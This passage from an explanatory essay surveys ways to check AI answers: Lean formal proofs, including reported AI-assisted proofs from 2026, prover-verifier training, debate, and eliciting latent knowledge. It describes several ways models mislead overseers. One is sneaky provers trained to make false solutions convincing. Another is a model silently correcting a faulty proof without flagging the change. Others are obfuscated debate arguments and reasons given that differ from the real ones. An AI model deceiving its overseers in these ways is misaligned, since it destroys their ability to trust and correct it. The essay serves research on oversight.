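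Christiano and colleagues use a simplified picture in which both the system and the person reason with a tidy network of linked probabilities. Real systems are messier, but the researchers argue that a training method should at least work in the tidy case, and they see no reason why mess would make honesty easier.

They recommend installing more cameras, which would help. But a capable enough system might find plans that fool every camera, and they think it dangerous to depend on adding sensors faster than the system finds ways around them. The Alignment Research Center later held a contest for better ideas. One proposal, described in its *ELK prize results*, uses pairs of imagined worlds in which the camera shows the same thing but the diamond is safe in only one. A human simulator gives the same answers in both worlds, so the proposal rewards reporters whose answers depend on what is really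 happening. However, a reporter could also earn that reward for answers that vary with some other hidden difference, such as the thief's route.

A bank can check its system's report that a postcode made no difference by rerunning the application with a different postcode. This works whether or not the system reports its reasons honestly. The owner of a vault who sees only a camera picture has no such test for what is actually inside.

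## Checking an answer whose reasoning nobody can follow

Multiplying 83 by 97 takes a minute with pencil and paper and gives 8,051. Finding the two primes from 8,051 takes longer because there is no obvious place to start, and the gap grows quickly with the size of the number. In February 2020 Fabrice Boudot and colleagues announced the two prime factors of a 250-digit number. Finding them took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on one processor core. A laptop can multiply them back together in a tiny fraction of a second.

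Nobody who does that multiplication needs to know how Boudot's team found the factors. If a superintelligence factored a 1,000-digit number by a method beyond human understanding, the same check would work, and the system could not pass off a wrong answer as right. So where an easy and certain test exists, people can catch both errors and deception without an explanation. But the multiplication does not show how to factor the next number, and a borrower who has been refused a loan needs an explanation she can use to plan her next application.

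Most questions have no such test. Researchers have tried to extend this kind of checking to harder questions and have made the most progress in mathematics.

### What a proof checker leaves to people

In ordinary papers, mathematicians skip steps they expect readers to fill in. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that a formal proof spells out every step in computer code, until each is basic enough for a program to verify. Lean, a programming language for writing such proofs, checks them with a small component called the kernel, so a mistake elsewhere in the software should not let a false proof through. Programmers have also written the kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

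On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture of 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the help of the company's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), declared full confidence in it. (Mathlib is a large library of mathematics written in Lean.) They had confirmed that:

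- the formal statement of the hypothesis says what mathematicians mean by it
- the code compiles without errors, as dozens of people found
- the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly that statement, and not a similar but easier one
- several independent checkers accept the proof.

Programs did most of this work, but only people can judge whether a formal statement matches its intended meaning. Suppose a bank wants a proof that none of its borrowers owes more each month than she earns. A programmer defines a borrower's surplus as her income minus her debt payments and proves that the surplus is never below zero. But Lean's subtraction on the counting numbers stops at zero, so 2,000 minus 2,500 is 0, and the proof is valid even if some borrowers owe more than they earn. This danger was small for the Riemann Hypothesis because experts had vetted the statement in Mathlib before Alpöge used it.

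People also have to check what a proof assumes. Park describes two attempts to formalise the disproof of Erdős's conjecture about points one unit apart. In one, an automated system lacked the number theory it needed and filled the gap with placeholders, which Lean accepted although they proved nothing. In the other, a team finished its proof by assuming two deep results without proving them. This is legitimate because the theorem lists both assumptions, but a reader who sees only that Lean accepted the code could easily think the team had proved more than it had.

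Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge as saying that he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". Mathematicians had already proved many theorems on the condition that the hypothesis is true, and those theorems now hold whether or not anyone understands why it is true. But the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, requires more than a certificate. It still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, and its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) ("Lean community certifies proof of the Riemann Hypothesis").

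### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. It also reports that 42% came with a complete Lean proof, while Quanta Magazine puts the share with formal proofs at about a third.

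OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong plus or minus sign had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others. Accounts differ on who found the errors. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found them. Proof checkers are very good at catching wrong signs, which supports one Cornell mathematician's suggestion to publish the formally verified results first.

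People have been much slower to confirm the results. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some of the unformalised proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

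One of the October results is a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry. The proof had still not passed checking in late November, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that the result had simplified his own work, but that he did not know whether anyone understood the proof yet. If the proof is wrong, whatever he has built on it may fail too.

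Even the results with Lean proofs needed people to check that the formal statements matched the original problems. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed this. The check is usually far less work than reading the proofs, and people can do it for a proof they don't understand. Five physicists did so for another OpenAI result, which concerns whether the equations behind much of particle physics are mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that on 10 November they declared themselves satisfied that the Lean code matched the problem, while writing of the accompanying 1,147-page proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it.

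Human reviewers and readers also miss errors. When the start-up Axiom Math used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages, it reported finding 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

### A correct theorem with the wrong explanation

OpenAI's formalised results come as both code that Lean checks and a paper that people read. The paper can be unfaithful to the code, even though readers naturally treat it as an explanation of the code.

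Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrated this with school algebra. They gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a faulty proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 the expression equals 1, but the factorisation gives −1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean. The code it returned compiled because the model had used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without flagging the change. A reader who knew only that Lean had accepted "the proof" would wrongly conclude that the written argument was sound.

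Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI had announced in September 2026 that its model had settled a long-standing question about whether solutions to these equations can break down. In one place, the paper's estimate uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean theorem needs five. Derivatives measure how a function changes, and needing more of them means assuming the function is smoother. In another place, the paper and the Lean code differ in both the estimate and the argument for it. Bastounis and colleagues say the Lean code does not show that the paper is right, but they do not claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach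 to mathematics does not add up*.

Formally proving a theorem makes the answer trustworthy, but it doesn't make the written explanation any more reliable. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. A mathematician who wants to learn the method, however, could spend months on a written argument that no program has checked.

### Rewarding a model for being easy to check

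Lean needs a precise statement, and most questions don't have one. Another approach is to train a model to write reasoning that a weaker reader can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), a team at OpenAI, tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, using primary-school mathematics problems with known answers:

1. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions. In some attempts its role is to be helpful, and in others to be sneaky.
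2. The researchers train a much smaller model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
3. They train the prover against that verifier. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
4. They train a new verifier on the latest solutions of both kinds, and repeat.

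The sneaky solutions teach the verifier. Without them, the prover could win approval with a confident tone or a tidy layout. Once the verifier has seen wrong solutions with the same tone and layout, those features no longer help, and the helpful prover does better by writing steps the verifier can follow.

The team also trained a prover with rewards for correct answers alone. It was the most accurate, but its solutions became harder to check. People with little time to judge them made nearly twice as many mistakes as they did with solutions from before that training. When the team included the verifier in training, people became better at judging the helpful solutions as training went on, although nobody had trained the model on human judgements. This is the most encouraging result because it suggests that a small model can stand in for a human reader.

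Training for checkability improved accuracy only about half as much as training for correctness alone. The researchers call this loss a legibility tax, and it resembles the extra computation needed when a smaller model reasons at greater length. People also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions as training went on. The procedure therefore teaches a model to write convincing false solutions as well as clear, correct ones, and whoever runs it has to be sure which role the released model plays.

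The method also depends on known answers, because without them the researchers could not tell how to reward each solution. On a problem that no person could solve, they would have to hope that habits learned on easier problems carried over. A checkable solution gives an argument for an answer but doesn't show how the model found it. This makes no difference for a sum, but a model could decide to refuse a loan for one reason and then write an easily checked case based on another.

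### Two models and a weaker judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI Safety via Debate* that two copies of a strong model should argue for opposing answers before a human judge, with the winner rewarded. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. The judge does not have to follow the whole argument. If every claim rests on three others, and so on for ten levels, there are 59,049 claims at the bottom. But the debaters pursue only the claims they disagree about, so the judge might follow a single path of ten steps and examine one claim at the end.

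The first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used pictures of handwritten digits, with a simple program as the judge. Two debaters saw the whole picture and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six.

Later experiments mostly used questions about long stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) used people as both debaters and judges. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88%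 of the time, compared with 60% without help, and weaker models acting as judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%. Training the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate, the opposite of what happened when a single model learned to win approval for its answers.

The debaters in these experiments had an advantage over the judge because they had read the story, and a quotation could settle many disputes. A superintelligence's advantage would be its reasoning. Kenton and colleagues (2024) compared the two situations in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. Debate beat a single adviser in both. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, as in mathematics and programming questions, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

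Two studies from 2025 also had mixed results. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, by Rahman and colleagues, found that people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 about 10% more accurately after a debate between two models than after advice from one. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues estimated how often weaker models could successfully oversee a stronger one. They measured strength with Elo ratings, as in chess, where a gap of 400 points means the stronger player is expected to score about 91%. At that gap, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debate game and 9.4% to 13.5% of the time in three other games. The rates fell as the gap widened.

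A dishonest debater may also make an argument so long that nobody can find the mistake in it. Barnes and Christiano (2020) described this in *Debate Update: Obfuscated Arguments Problem*, after watching people debate physics questions. For example, suppose one debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime. The other knows it is not, because a quick test can show that a number has factors without revealing them. The first debater splits the claim into two, that the number has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and that it has none in the upper half. One of these must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which. If she has to guess at each of ten such splits, she reaches the false claim about one time in 1,024. Otherwise she disputes something true, and the judge rules against her.

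Here the judge could run the quick test. A question about medicine or economic policy may have no such test, and the honest debater then knows only that there is an error somewhere in a thousand pages. An AI system could produce such an argument without knowing where the error is either.

The most developed reply is *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras. One debater breaks the claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates the probability of each instead of picking out the false one. The first debater may dispute any of those estimates, and the debate continues on that point. This lets an honest debater express a general doubt. If a conclusion needs 1,000 independent steps and each is 99.9% likely to be right, the conclusion is only about 37% likely, although no single step looks suspicious.

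Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win under these rules without much more computing power than her opponent, provided that the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the steps don't change the conclusion much. The chain of 1,000 steps is not stable, because raising the probability of each step from 99.9% to 99.99%, a difference no judge could detect, raises the probability of the conclusion from about 37% to about 90%. The guarantee therefore covers conclusions supported by many separate pieces of evidence, but not those that fail if a single step is wrong. It doesn't cover long mathematical proofs, but those can be checked with Lean. Nobody knows how many of the questions people would want to ask a superintelligence have a stable argument, and the theorem does not establish whether training would produce debaters who play this well.

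### Decisions without a test of correctness

A bank can formally check parts of a lending system. De Moura's *Lean* (2026) describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote a file-compression program in Lean and proved it correct for every possible input. A bank could similarly prove that its software adds up the points correctly, that a higher income never lowers anyone's score, or that two applicants who differ only in ethnicity always get the same decision. The rule that refused people who had recently moved would pass that last test, although it excluded one group twice as often as another.

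No proof can show that the bank was right to refuse the loan, because there is no agreed definition of "right" to write in Lean. It could mean that the applicant would have defaulted, which nobody finds out once the bank has turned her away. It could mean that lending to people like her would have lost the bank money on average, which depends on who counts as like her. Or it could mean that the rule was fair, which people dispute. Park wants AI systems used for consequential reasoning to put their most important claims into machine-checkable form, but accepts that a valid proof can still rest on false premises or answer a badly specified question.

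Policy recommendations raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Suppose a government asks an AI system whether to close a rural hospital. A program could verify that the promised savings follow from the forecast number of patients, but it could not verify the forecast or settle how many extra minutes in an ambulance are acceptable to save a million pounds. Debate is better suited to such questions, since a judge can weigh arguments that nobody can prove. But two judges who weigh distance and cost differently could accept every fact in the same debate and reach different decisions, so residents would still have reason to ask whose priorities the system had learned.

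Even if the bank could prove that the applicant would have defaulted, it would still owe her an explanation. The duties to explain in Regulation B and the GDPR do not depend on the bank being wrong, and she would still need to know what to change.
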